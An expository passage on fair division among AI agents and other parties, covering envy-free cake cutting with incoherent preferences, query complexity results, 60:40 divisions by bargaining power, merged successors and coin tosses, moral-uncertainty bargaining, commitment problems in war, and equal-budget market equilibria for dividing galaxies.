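Dropping either one can make envy-free division impossible. *Envy-free division via configuration spaces* (Panina and Živaljević, 2021) gives the example of people who will only take the end of a baguette. If three people insist on an end even when it has shrunk to nothing, they can't all be satisfied, because a baguette has only two ends.

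For the other assumption, suppose three agents all judge a piece by its water and look at its ore only to break ties. Nobody will accept a piece with less water than another, so all three pieces must have the same amount. Everyone then wants the piece with the most ore, so somebody is envious unless the ore is equal too. The division can fail because a tiny change in the water can reverse the agents' choice, even though their preferences are complete and have no cycles.

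In practice, the agents would stop at some tolerance. Su's tolerance is a physical size, such as a metre of ground, rather than an amount of utility, so an agent without a numerical scale of value can still say that it doesn't care about a metre.

### What an incoherent agent can get away with

The mediator never asks an agent how much better one piece is than another, or to compare pieces from different cuts. Su also counts a piece as preferred if the agent "does not think any other piece is better", which allows for agents with gaps in their preferences.

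Suppose a hungry agent can't rank every pair of pieces, but its strict preferences have no cycles and are continuous, meaning that if it prefers piece 2 to piece 1 at some cut, it still does when the lines move by a small enough distance. Without cycles, at least one of the three pieces is unbeaten, so the agent can always name a piece to which it prefers no other. Its preferences are also closed, meaning that a piece unbeaten at every cut in a convergent sequence is unbeaten at the limit. If another piece beat it at the limit, continuity implies that the same piece would beat it at nearby cuts in the sequence too. Su's proof therefore still applies, and the agents get a division that is envy-free in the weak sense.

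Gaps can still leave the agent that has them worse off. Suppose A could not rank the three pieces of the even cut in the worked grid. Each possible answer would produce one full triangle, but a different one. If we average the three cuts as before, A gets 6⅔ km in the west for answering 1, 3⅓ km in the middle for answering 2, and 6⅔ km in the east for answering 3. Arbitrary answers would also affect A's share on a finer grid, where it would have more questions to answer.

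The theorem still holds when an agent chooses inconsistently between cuts. Panina and Živaljević describe an agent that faces two cuts whose first two pieces are identical. It chooses the first piece from one cut and the second piece from the other, for no apparent reason. No fixed set of values for the pieces would explain both choices. Avvakumov and Karasev write in *Envy-free division using mapping degree* (2019) that agents may use "an arbitrary complicated logic or no logic at all".

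A cycle among the three pieces of a single cut is a real problem, because every piece then has another that beats it and the agent has no answer in Su's sense. This can rule out an envy-free division. Suppose B and C want as much land as possible. A wants the same, except that when two pieces differ in length by less than 1%, it ignores length and follows a cycle among the three pieces. (At exactly 1%, it prefers a piece only if both rules favour it.) Whatever the cut, B and C must each get a longest piece to avoid envy, which leaves A with the third. If A's piece is more than 1% shorter than theirs, A prefers either of theirs. If the difference is 1% or less, A still prefers the one that the cycle puts ahead of its own.

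Such cycles may be rare in capable AI systems, as they were in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. A language model would also probably name a piece if asked, even if its preferences were cyclic. If its choices are hungry and closed, the method finds a division in which the model gets the piece it would pick from all three. But a model with cyclic preferences would still pay to swap that piece for one of the others, which is the first step of a money pump.

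An agent whose answers are unstable may reject its piece when the mediator comes back with the final cut. Sperner's lemma doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't require consistency. Even random answers produce a full triangle as long as nobody picks an empty piece. The order of the questions can also sway a language model, so the mediator should ask about the final cut several times, in different orders.

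Su's method lets an agent's choice depend on the entire cut, but it can't handle preferences that depend on what the other agents choose, however consistent those preferences are. For example, an agent may want piece 2 only when piece 1 is small. But if it wants piece 2 only when B doesn't get piece 1, it can't answer the mediator's question.

### When an agent would rather have nothing

Agents may not be hungry if parts of the resource are a burden, such as polluted land that the owner has to clean up. In *Envy-Free Cake Division Without Assuming the Players Prefer Nonempty Pieces*, Meunier and Zerbib (2018) assumed only that each of n agents is willing to choose one of the n pieces when none is empty. If some pieces are empty, an agent may prefer an empty one. They proved that an envy-free division still exists under this assumption if n is prime or 4.

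Avvakumov and Karasev settled the remaining cases. An envy-free division always exists if n is a power of a prime, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. For every other n, starting with 6, they constructed a case in which all the agents have the same preferences and no division into unbroken pieces is envy-free.

An envy-free division is guaranteed for seven agents but not for six. The proof uses a whole-number count that must be zero if no envy-free division exists. The count is 1 for one simple set of preferences, and changing the preferences can only change it by certain amounts. When the number of agents is a power of a prime, such as seven, those amounts are all multiples of that prime, so the count can never reach zero. For six agents, the amounts are built from 6, 15 and 20, which have no common factor greater than 1, so the argument doesn't rule out zero.

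An envy-free division exists for any number of agents if we make either of two changes. The first is to let the agents leave some pieces unowned, as Avvakumov and Karasev show. This may be acceptable for polluted land but probably not for debts. The second is to restrict the agents' values. *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning* (Barman and Verma, 2025) proves that it is enough for each agent to value the whole at zero or more and never value two separate pieces together at more than the sum of their values. These conditions require values that can be added, which an incoherent agent may not have.

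Knowing that a division exists doesn't help the agents find it. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, proved that when three or more agents divide a mixture of good and bad parts, no procedure can put a fixed limit on the expected number of questions. This is true even if the agents accept approximate envy-freeness and a fixed chance of failure.

### Kuhn's rule

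Agents that disagree about what is good and what is bad can use a rule that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1967. It promises less than envy-freeness, but it finishes quickly. Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe how it works for three agents:

1. A divides everything, good and bad, into three parts it values equally.
2. B and C each say which parts they accept. An agent accepts a part if it is worth at least the agent's minMax, which for three agents is the value of the best part in the worst possible three-way division. Any division has at least one part this good, so both agents accept something.
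3. If B and C can take different parts that they accept, they do so, and A gets the third.
4. Otherwise, both accept only one part, and it is the same one. A takes one of the parts they both rejected. B and C then put the other two parts back together and cut and choose.

Each agent is guaranteed at least its minMax. A gets it because its three parts are equally good, so each is as good as the best part of that division. The risky case for B is step 4, where it has to share what A leaves. However B and C split the remainder, their two parts and A's part make a three-way division, so at least one of the three is worth B's minMax or more. B rejected A's part, so one of the other two must be worth that much. B gets that one if it chooses, and if it cuts, its guarantee is at least as high.

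A can still end up envious. Suppose A values each of the three parts at 1 and leaves with one. When B and C redivide the other two, they might create one share that A values at 1.7 and another that it values at 0.3, and A would envy whoever gets the larger share.

Kuhn's rule also requires harder judgments than the Simmons–Su method. A has to find three parts it values equally, which may be impossible if its preferences have gaps. B and C have to compare a part in front of them with the best part of an imaginary division. If their preferences are inconsistent between cuts, they could accept the wrong parts, whereas this inconsistency is harmless when the mediator only asks which piece they prefer.

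### What exact division costs

The Simmons–Su method approaches an envy-free division but may not reach one. Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that, when three or more agents must each get one unbroken piece, no procedure can always find an exactly envy-free division in a finite number of queries.

Researchers usually count two kinds of query: what a given stretch is worth to an agent, and where a stretch would have to end to be worth a given amount to that agent. Both require cardinal utility, and the exact methods also assume that values are additive.

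Even approximate division into unbroken pieces can take many more queries as the number of agents grows. Let ε be the most envy the agents will tolerate, as a fraction of the value of the whole. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, proved that for up to five agents, the number of queries needed grows only like a power of log(1/ε). For seven or more, it grows at least as fast as the cube root of 1/ε, so reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 can require ten times as many queries. Nobody knows which pattern holds for six agents. The same growth applies to the Simmons–Su method, because a mediator could work out which piece an agent would choose by asking it for the numerical value of each one.

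An exact division is possible in a limited number of queries if a share can consist of many separate pieces. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published the first such protocol for any number of agents in 2016. Ye and Bai (2026) explain its main idea in *Cutting Down the Tower*. The protocol first hands out part of the resource without creating envy. Suppose one agent values its own share at 0.40, a rival's share at 0.30, and everything still unallocated at 0.08. It would not envy this rival even if the rival got all the rest. Ye and Bai say the agent *dominates* the rival. Once every agent in one group dominates every agent outside it, the group can leave with its shares, and the others divide the remainder by the same method.

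To do this, the protocol has to shrink the remainder. One agent cuts it into n pieces it values equally, and the protocol hands out parts of them so that no agent envies another. The cutter and at least one other agent each get a piece that the cutter values at 1/n of the remainder, so by the cutter's valuation at most (n − 2)/n of it is left, or a third with three agents. But an agent may prefer its own share to another's by only a tiny amount, and shrinking the remainder below that amount could take any number of rounds. Aziz and Mackenzie solved this problem by making an enormous number of partial divisions and exchanging pieces within them.

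Their limit on the number of queries was a tower of six n's, meaning n to the power of n to the power of n and so on. For n = 2, where cutting and choosing takes two queries, the formula gives 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Alexandr Sokolov

 brought this down to roughly n to the power 8n² in 2023, and progress in the autumn of 2026 was much faster. In September, Ye and Bai cut the number to about 2ⁿ, multiplied by a power of n. They showed that a modest number of partial divisions is enough if the protocol first discards the ones that could cause conflicts. In October, Psomas published *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (2026), a protocol that needs somewhat more queries but has a short, elementary proof. The same month, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, found a randomized protocol whose expected number of queries grows roughly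 like n³⁰.

Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, then removed the randomness in November. His protocol needs on the order of n⁶ log n queries. Earlier protocols had to search through possible ways of matching agents with trimmed pieces. Aziz tests all the matchings together, with shared queries, and each failed test eliminates at least half of those left. For ten agents, there are 3,628,800 possible matchings, but about 22 tests are enough. The best lower bound is still on the order of n². Ariel Procaccia proved it in 2009, and Farhadi and Hajiaghayi have now extended it to randomized protocols.

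So the number of queries is no longer a good reason for agents with additive values to avoid exact division. Incoherent agents gain little from this progress, though. Checking for domination only requires an agent to compare its own share with a rival's share plus the whole remainder, but it has to put numbers on pieces to answer the queries. The protocol also relies on additivity to keep earlier comparisons valid as shares grow. The Simmons–Su method is still better for an agent that can only pick its favorite piece.

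### Tastes that link two resources

Values are not additive if an agent wants resources in combination, such as chips and the power to run them. *Two-Player Envy-Free Multi-Cake Division* (Cloutier, Nyman and Su, 2009) studies two agents that share two cakes. A mediator cuts each cake once, and each agent takes one piece of each. The division is difficult when the piece an agent wants from one cake depends on which piece it gets from the other. Otherwise, the agent can treat the cakes as separate problems.

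Cloutier and colleagues give the example of a company with two part-time employees, Alice and Bob, who must cover a morning and an afternoon shift on each of two days. The cakes are the two days' wages, which their boss can split between the shifts as she likes. Alice strongly prefers to work the same shift on both days, and Bob strongly prefers one morning and one afternoon. If both follow these preferences, they choose the same shift on one of the days. The boss could make a shift unattractive by paying very little for it, but Cloutier and colleagues constructed preferences for which no split of the wages prevents this clash.

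This result rules out a stronger condition than ordinary envy-freeness. Under that condition, each agent must like its pair of pieces at least as much as every other pair it could have picked, including pairs that nobody gets. Ordinary envy-freeness compares only the two pairs that the agents receive, and cutting and choosing can still achieve it. Alice moves both lines together until she likes the two left pieces as much as the two right ones, and Bob takes the pair he prefers. He doesn't envy her, but he would rather have one left piece and one right piece.

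The mediator can solve this problem by cutting one of the two cakes into three pieces. There is then always a division in which both agents get their favourite pair, with one piece left over. With three cakes, three pieces of each are not always enough, but four are. For more agents and cakes, *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) records the question of whether any fixed number of pieces per cake is always enough.

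## Agents of unequal strength: a 60:40 division

The methods so far treat the agents as equals. Envy-freeness rules out a 60:40 division of anything uniform, because an agent with 40 tonnes of iron would rather have its rival's 60. But if two agents agree that the first would win a war between them with probability 60%, the first may have no reason to accept half.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks a stronger agent usually wouldn't accept an equal split. He scores losing the contest as 0 and winning it as 100. An agent with probability p of winning then expects 100p from fighting, and will reject any deal worth less to it. Here the stronger agent needs at least 60 and the weaker one at least 40. Tomasik sees no way around the fact that agents with more power get more of what they want, even though many people feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

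Because war destroys resources, the odds of winning don't determine the shares on their own. Suppose both agents value the resource in proportion to its amount, and a war would destroy a sixth of it. The first agent then expects 60% of what survives, which is half of the original amount, and the second expects a third of the original. Both do better than they would in a war if the first agent gets between a half and two thirds. A 60:40 division is a natural choice in this range because it splits the sixth saved by avoiding war in the same ratio as the odds. Even with equal shares, the first agent would do no worse than in a war.

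### Why a merged agent won't divide 60:40

In Alexander's example, the two AIs merge into a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. One might expect it to spend 60% of the metal on paperclips. Suppose there is one unit of metal, the first agent's goal gets x of it, and both values rise in a straight line, so that u = x and v = 1 − x. The successor maximizes

0.6u + 0.4v = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

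This is largest when x = 1, so the successor makes nothing but paperclips. A 60:40 division scores only 0.52, against 0.60 for giving all the metal to the first agent's goal. Changing the weights doesn't help, because whichever goal has the larger weight gets all the metal. If the weights are equal, every division scores 0.5, so the successor has no reason to choose one over another.

Tomasik gives a paperclip maximizer twice the power of a staple maximizer, adds up their values as 2·(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), and concludes that two thirds of the resources go to paperclips. That is right if (2, 1) is a budget, but a successor with (2, 1) as its goal would value each paperclip as much as two staples and make only paperclips.

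The result is less extreme if each extra unit of metal matters less than the last. With u = √x and v = √(1 − x), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a division of about 69:31, and a 60:40 division requires a weight of about 0.55 for the first agent. The weight and the share match exactly if values are logarithmic, but not in general. When values are linear, agents that want 60:40 need something other than a weighted sum. They can divide the metal, hold a lottery with 60:40 odds, or have the successor maximize a different formula, such as the product u^0.6 · v^0.4, which is largest at x = 0.6.

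The all-or-nothing result can be better for both agents on average. Suppose they are equally strong and merge before they know which product will need less metal. There is an even chance that a unit of metal will make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and an even chance that it will make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If they divide each unit equally, each agent expects 0.75 of its product. A successor that gives their goals equal weight puts all the metal into the product that needs less, so each agent expects 1. However, one of them will end up with nothing, and a small error in the estimates of how much metal each product needs could change which one.

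### Tossing a coin before merging

Some agents would refuse every merger based on a weighted sum. In a second example from 2008, Dai imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so an equal division is worthless to both. A successor that maximizes the sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

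Both AIs might accept a successor that gave each goal an even chance. But an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one. Similarly, the AIs with the locked safe could agree on a successor that tries both combinations, but a successor that averaged their beliefs would consider neither worth trying. Dai suggested that standard decision theory suits individuals, and that agents representing groups may need a broader idea of rationality.

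In later forum discussions, people pointed out that the AIs could toss the coin before building a successor. They would hand over their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and build a successor that maximizes the winner's utility function. This successor breaks no rules, and if one AI is stronger, they can weight the coin 60:40 in its favor. But the loser would want to back out afterwards, so both must give up control before the toss.

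Others think that a group can reasonably care about fairness and therefore prefer a coin toss to either outcome. But a successor with this preference would want to toss again as soon as the coin had landed, so it has to treat the first toss as binding.

An incoherent agent can take part in a lottery more easily than in a weighted sum, because the winner takes all the resources and uses them as it likes. But the agent still has to judge whether a 60% chance of getting everything is better than a guaranteed share, and it may be unable to make that comparison.

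### Three claims against two

Dividing the resource avoids these problems if the agents can define what 60% means. "A share worth 60% of the whole" depends on a numerical scale, just as "half the value" does. One way to avoid specifying a fraction is to treat the first agent as three claimants and the second as two, and divide the resource equally among the five.

In *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled*, Brandl and Mackenzie (2025) trace this idea to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus in 1948 and illustrate it with a knife that moves across a cake from left to right. Suppose the cake is a strip of land running 10 km from west to east. The first agent values every kilometre equally. The second puts 80% of the value in the easternmost 4 km and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other 6 km.

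Each claimant marks the point where the land to its west is worth a fifth of the total. The first agent's claimants mark 2 km and the second agent's mark 6 km. Whoever has the westernmost mark takes the land up to it and leaves, so one of the first agent's claimants gets the first 2 km. The others then mark off another fifth of the total from there. The first agent's next two marks are at 4 km and 6 km, and the second agent's are at about 6.3 km and 6.7 km, so the first agent wins both rounds. It ends up with the western 6 km, worth 60% of the total to it. The second agent gets the rest, worth 80% to it.

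The first agent is guaranteed three fifths only if its values are additive. Otherwise, three pieces that are each worth a fifth could together be worth little more than one, as with copies of the same map.

Two agents can also make this division without naming any numbers. The second agent cuts the land into five parts that it finds equally good, and the first takes its three favourites. If both have additive values, the second gets exactly two fifths and the first gets at least three fifths. If their values aren't additive, they can still follow the procedure, but it doesn't guarantee those fractions.

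Brandl and Mackenzie also show when an agent's ranking of pieces determines additive values. Their conditions resemble those that turn a ranking of events by likelihood into probabilities. For instance, the ranking must be complete, and adding the same land to two pieces must never reverse the agent's preference between them. So an agent can work out 60% from ordinal judgments, but only if it is coherent enough to have a numerical scale.

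Odds that aren't round numbers require more claimants. A 60.1% share requires 1,000, and the moving knife then needs 500,500 queries. A more efficient protocol by Ágnes Cseh and Tamás Fleiner needs at most 20. If an agent's share is an irrational number, such as the roughly 61.8% given by the golden ratio, Brandl and Mackenzie prove that no procedure is guaranteed to finish within any fixed number of queries. This hardly matters in practice, since two agents are unlikely to know the odds of a war to three decimal places.

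### Sixty percent of the iron

Measuring shares in physical amounts is simpler. The first agent takes 60% of the iron, 60% of the fuel and 60% of the processor time, and the second takes the rest. Neither agent needs a numerical scale of value, and both can check the amounts. An agent that can't compare iron with fuel can still accept this deal if it prefers its share to a war.

The agents still have to agree on what to measure. If they divide a circular territory by radius and the first agent takes the inner 60%, it gets only 36% of the area. Unique things, like the reef and the library, can't be divided by percentage.

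Equal amounts of a resource can also have very different values, depending on the agent. The table shows the value of each share for four kinds of agent, where the whole resource is worth 1. In every row, a lottery for the whole resource with 60:40 odds would be worth 0.60 to the first agent and 0.40 to the second.

| How value depends on the fraction x | Value of 60% to the first agent | Value of 40% to the second agent |
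|---|---|---|
| In proportion (x) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Diminishing returns (√x) | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Increasing returns (x²) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Nothing below 60%, everything from 60% up | 1 | 0 |

If both agents have diminishing returns, both prefer the division to the lottery. Tomasik's example is egoists who mainly want one immortal copy of themselves, so a small share is nearly as good to them as the whole universe. If both agents have increasing returns, both prefer the lottery. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size, though he thinks such agents are rare. The last row returns to Dai's example, where the first agent prefers the division and the second prefers the lottery.

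### Moral theories as property owners

Philosophers have a similar problem when a single person is torn between moral theories that share no scale of value. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours helping future generations. A popular approach is to maximize expected value across the theories. If each theory rates its own cause as five times as good per dollar as the other, and h percent of the money goes to health, the expected value is

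0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

Health therefore gets all the money, for the same reason that the successor makes only paperclips. Lloyd instead imagines an agent for each theory and gives the two agents 60% and 40% of the budget. They can spend their money as they like or make contracts with each other.

Contracts matter when the agents would otherwise undo each other's work. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a donor who gives equal credence to a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If half the money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so the agents representing them agree to spend all the money on nets.

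Often several contracts would benefit both sides. Lloyd tentatively suggests a way to choose among them without a scale of value. The method starts with a list of every efficient contract that leaves each agent at least as well off as its starting share does. An agent's satisfaction with a contract is the fraction of the list that the agent likes no better than that contract. The rule picks the contract where the less satisfied agent is as satisfied as possible. For example, if the agents are negotiating how many hours, between 10 and 20, one of them will work for a fixed payment, they settle on 15.

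This works for theories that only rank options, but the result depends on how the agents measure the resource. The midpoint between 10 and 20 hours is 15 hours, but if the agents measured time in squared hours, the midpoint would be 250, or about 15.8 hours. Lloyd assumes that some measures, like ordinary hours, are privileged. Gaps in preferences are harder to deal with, because an agent that can't rank a contract against its starting share can't tell whether the contract would leave it worse off. Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the idea of starting shares but consider only theories with a cardinal scale. They choose the contract that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, a rule from the mathematician John Nash.

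The outcome also depends on what happens if the agents fail to agree. If they then face a lottery instead of a division, an agent that dislikes risk is in a weak position. In an example from Lloyd, the stronger side values its share at the square root of the amount, so it values a guaranteed 36% as much as a 60% chance of everything. A version of Nash's formula then gives it only about half. War is also a lottery, so a cautious AI with a 60% chance of winning might have to settle for equal shares.

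One objection to this approach as a guide for one person is that people should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, where splitting resources in proportion to confidence is often a mistake. Lloyd replies that factual uncertainty doesn't create the same problem of comparing values, and that moral errors don't average out over many decisions, because a wrong moral theory is wrong every time. The objection doesn't apply to two AIs, since they are separate agents with separate claims.

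Another objection is that the division ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. If a theory were revised so that everything mattered a hundred times as much, its share would stay the same. Lloyd denies that stakes can be meaningfully compared between theories. Between rival AIs, ignoring the stakes is an advantage, because an AI can't get a larger share by claiming to care more.

A third problem is whether to bargain over decisions one at a time or together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case with two decisions, one much more important to the first theory and the other much more important to the second. If the theories bargain over both decisions at once, each gets its way on the one that matters more to it. If they bargain over them separately, a coin toss settles each decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose bargaining over whatever plans the person is able to decide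 on now. If AIs can plan further ahead than people, they could include more decisions in a single deal.

### When the shares change the odds

Lloyd can assume that the imaginary agents will keep their contracts. He also recalculates their shares whenever the person's confidence in the theories changes, so that past beliefs don't control present choices. Two AIs that recalculated their shares in the same way would renegotiate whenever their relative strength changed. The division itself could change their relative strength, because an agent can turn land, energy and computing power into weapons.

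Fearon (1996) studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using a model of two states. In each period, one state proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period.

In a simpler version, the agents keep resetting their shares to match their current chances of winning. If the ratio of their chances is the square of the ratio of their shares, an agent with 60% of the resources has a 69% chance of winning. Its share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the ratio of their chances is only the square root of the ratio of their shares, 60% of the resources gives a 55% chance, and the share falls to 55%, then 53%, then 51%. Fearon found the same two patterns in his model. When extra territory greatly improves a state's chances, the larger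 state gradually takes nearly everything. When extra territory improves them only a little, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division.

Neither pattern involves a war. The state losing territory, whether it is the larger or the smaller, gives way each time because a small concession leaves it no worse off than fighting would. Fearon's proof assumes that the states don't enjoy risk, that they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that the odds of winning a war change smoothly with territory.

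War becomes possible if a small gain in land would sharply raise one agent's chance of winning. Suppose the first agent holds the half of the land west of a river and would win a war with probability 60%. Each agent would lose the equivalent of 5% of the land by fighting, so the first expects 55% from war and isn't satisfied with half. But any foothold east of the river would raise its chance of winning to 90%, and the second agent could then expect to keep at most about 15% in the next round of bargaining. The second agent expects 35% from fighting now, so it fights rather than give up a foothold. Both would prefer a permanent 60:40 division, but the first agent has no way to commit to stopping at 60%.

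Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that research on war emphasizes commitment problems, like this one, and information problems as the reasons bargaining fails. AIs might be better than states at making binding promises. For example, they could rewrite themselves to stop wanting more than the agreed share, or jointly build a third system to enforce the agreement. A 60:40 division could then last even if the odds later moved to 90:10.

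Commitment doesn't solve the information problem by itself. If the first agent thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the second thinks its own chance is 50%, their minimum demands add up to 120% of the resource, and they can't agree unless the losses from war would be large enough to close the gap. The first agent may be relying on a weapon that works only while it stays secret. The second could promise a larger share in return for proof, but it would need a way to check the proof without learning how to defeat the weapon.

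Promises about the future also can't undo what agents do before they reach a deal. If shares depend on power, each agent has a reason to arm before it negotiates, and one that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. Tomasik reasons this way about his own cause, reducing wild animal suffering. The movement is small but could grow, so he wouldn't settle early for too little.

Distance makes promises harder to check. Tomasik considers a civilization spread across the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years wide, so a message from the centre takes 55 million years to reach the edge. Inspectors could travel to distant galaxies as digital copies, but the local powers might destroy them. An agent's goals might also drift over billions of years, even if it meant to keep its promise. Tomasik suggests settling the division before anyone sends out the first self-copying probes, or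 mixing the factions within every galaxy so that each can watch the other. But if one faction wiped out the other in a distant galaxy, those elsewhere might never be able to confirm it.

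## Equal budgets and trade: dividing galaxies by exchange

Giving each agent a fixed fraction of every resource is simple, but each agent then holds things that the other could use better. This inefficiency is the strongest argument for merging, because a merged agent can put every resource to its best use without the bargaining that separate owners need.

Trade can often avoid the loss. Take the earlier case in which two equally strong agents don't yet know whether paperclips or thumbtacks will need less metal, and each expects 0.75 of its product from an equal division but 1 from a merger. They could instead exchange promises: the first agent gets all the metal if paperclips turn out cheaper, and the second gets it all if thumbtacks do. Each then has an even chance of making two of its product and an even chance of making none, so each expects 1, as in the merger. (They must make the promises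 binding, because the loser will want to back out.)

### Equal budgets

Agents with many resources to divide can make all their trades at once through a mediator. The mediator gives each agent the same number of tokens, which can only be used to buy these resources, and announces a price for each resource. The agents say what they would buy at those prices. If they want more of a resource than there is, the mediator raises its price, and if some would be left over, the mediator lowers it.

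A *competitive equilibrium from equal budgets* is a set of prices and a division that meet three conditions. Each agent can afford its bundle, each agent prefers no other bundle it can afford, and the bundles together use no more than the available resources. The agents could also start with equal shares of every resource and trade at these prices, which would give them equal budgets.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 nearby galaxies and 20 distant ones, and each has 100 tokens. A values one nearby galaxy as much as four distant ones. B values one distant galaxy as much as two nearby ones. If every galaxy costs 6⅔ tokens, A wants 15 nearby galaxies, but there are only 10. B wants 15 distant ones, which leaves 5 unsold. So the mediator raises the price of a nearby galaxy to 10 tokens and lowers the price of a distant one to 5. A now buys all the nearby galaxies and B buys all the distant ones.

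To see how much they gain, let a distant galaxy score 1 for A and a nearby one score 1 for B.

| Bundle | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything (5 nearby, 10 distant) | 30 | 25 |
| What each agent buys | 40 | 40 |
| Everything | 60 | 50 |

A successor that added up these scores would use the galaxies in the same way, so here trade achieves everything a merger would. But the mediator never needed the scores. Balasko and Tvede (2009) recall in *General Equilibrium without Utility Functions* that Léon Walras, who founded this theory, assumed cardinal utilities, and that Vilfredo Pareto then showed that rankings are enough.

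The outcome is also envy-free in the weak form. The proof takes three lines:

1. All agents face the same prices with the same budget, so A can afford B's bundle.
2. In equilibrium, any bundle that A prefers to its own costs more than A's budget.
3. Therefore A does not prefer B's bundle to its own.

*Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2018) traces this argument to the economist Duncan Foley in 1967. The argument works for any number of agents and doesn't assume that A can rank every pair of bundles or that its preferences are free of cycles.

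It assumes that the agents take the prices as given, which is doubtful when there are only two. Suppose A claims to like all galaxies equally. The mediator then has to charge 6⅔ tokens for every galaxy, because if one kind were cheaper, A would claim to want only that kind. B buys 15 distant galaxies, and A gets the other 5 and all the nearby ones. A's score rises to 45 and B's falls to 30. If A knew B's tastes exactly, it could push B's score down to about 25, much as a cutter that knows the chooser's tastes can keep most of the benefit for itself. But it couldn't push the score any lower, because B can always afford half of everything.

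### When an equilibrium exists

An envy-free equilibrium is useful only if there is one. Mas-Colell (1974), in *An equilibrium existence theorem without complete or transitive preferences*, proved that agents with gaps and cycles in their preferences can still have an equilibrium. The theorem replaces completeness and transitivity with much weaker conditions:

- No bundle is better than itself.
- If two bundles are both better than a third, so is any mixture of the two.
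- If one bundle is better than another, it stays better when both change by a small enough amount.

The usual versions of the theorem also assume that the resources are divisible and that each agent starts with some of every resource.

The first condition is needed because an agent that preferred a bundle to itself could never be satisfied with it.

The condition on mixtures rules out agents that want one thing or another but not some of both. In the earlier example, two agents share one unit of each of two metals. One makes an alloy from equal amounts, and the other can use only one metal at a time. Each starts with half of each metal. The alloy-maker does best to keep what it has, whatever the prices. The other agent wants to sell its half unit of the more expensive metal and buy more of the cheaper one, but the alloy-maker won't sell, so no prices can balance supply and demand.

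The third condition is continuity. Fonseca's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* shows what can happen without it. Suppose an agent is choosing a number from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of its budget to spend on energy. It prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, except that it prefers 0 to 1. This sudden reversal at 1 breaks continuity and leaves the agent with no best choice, because every number below 1 has a better one just above it, and 0 is better than 1.

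The assumption about starting shares prevents another kind of jump. If an agent owned only iron and the price of iron fell to zero, the agent would suddenly be unable to buy anything with a price above zero. An equal split of everything avoids this. *Existence of Walrasian Equilibria with Discontinuous, Non-Ordered, Interdependent and Price-dependent Preferences* (He and Yannelis, 2015) gives a weaker form of continuity that makes this assumption unnecessary.

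Under these conditions, even an agent with cyclic preferences can find something to buy. Suppose an agent can afford three units in total and prefers land to metal, metal to energy, and energy to land. It compares two bundles by matching each unit in one against each unit in the other and counting wins. Three units of land lose to three units of energy, which lose to three units of metal, which lose to three units of land. But nothing affordable beats one unit of each, because any unit matched against that bundle wins once, loses once and ties once. The agent can choose this bundle because a market lets it mix resources. It couldn't mix pieces under the Simmons–Su method, so a cycle among the three pieces could leave it with no answer.

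Fonseca gives a proof by Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein that such an unbeaten bundle always exists. For each affordable bundle x, they find the affordable bundle that beats x most securely, meaning that the two bundles could change the most before the agent stopped preferring it to x. If several tie, they include all mixtures of them. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some bundle is a mixture of the bundles found for it in this way. If any affordable bundle beat this one, all the bundles in the mixture would beat it, and so would the mixture. But the mixture is the bundle itself, and no bundle is better than itself, so no affordable bundle beats it.

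To get from one agent's choice to an equilibrium, He and Yannelis add an imaginary player that sets the prices, an idea from Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. This player wants the highest possible prices for whatever the agents demand in excess of supply. When neither the agents nor this player wants to change anything, the demands fit the supply.

The theorem doesn't give a way to find the prices. Balasko and Tvede study a smooth class of preferences that need not be complete or transitive. They show that when agents with such preferences need to trade only a little, there is only one equilibrium, and repeated price adjustments lead to it. They don't show this for large trades, such as all the nearby galaxies for all the distant ones. If there were several equilibria, the agents might have to bargain over which one to use.

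### What agents with gaps gain from trade

An outcome is efficient if no mutual gain is left, but for an agent with gaps in its preferences, it isn't obvious which changes leave it no worse off. If moving to a bundle the agent can't rank against its current one counted as leaving it no worse off, almost any change could pass as harmless.

Bade and Segal-Halevi use a stricter test for mutual gain. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a family whose members each have complete preferences but must share one bundle. The family prefers one bundle to another only if its members agree. A change is a mutual gain only if it makes no member of any family worse off and at least one better off.

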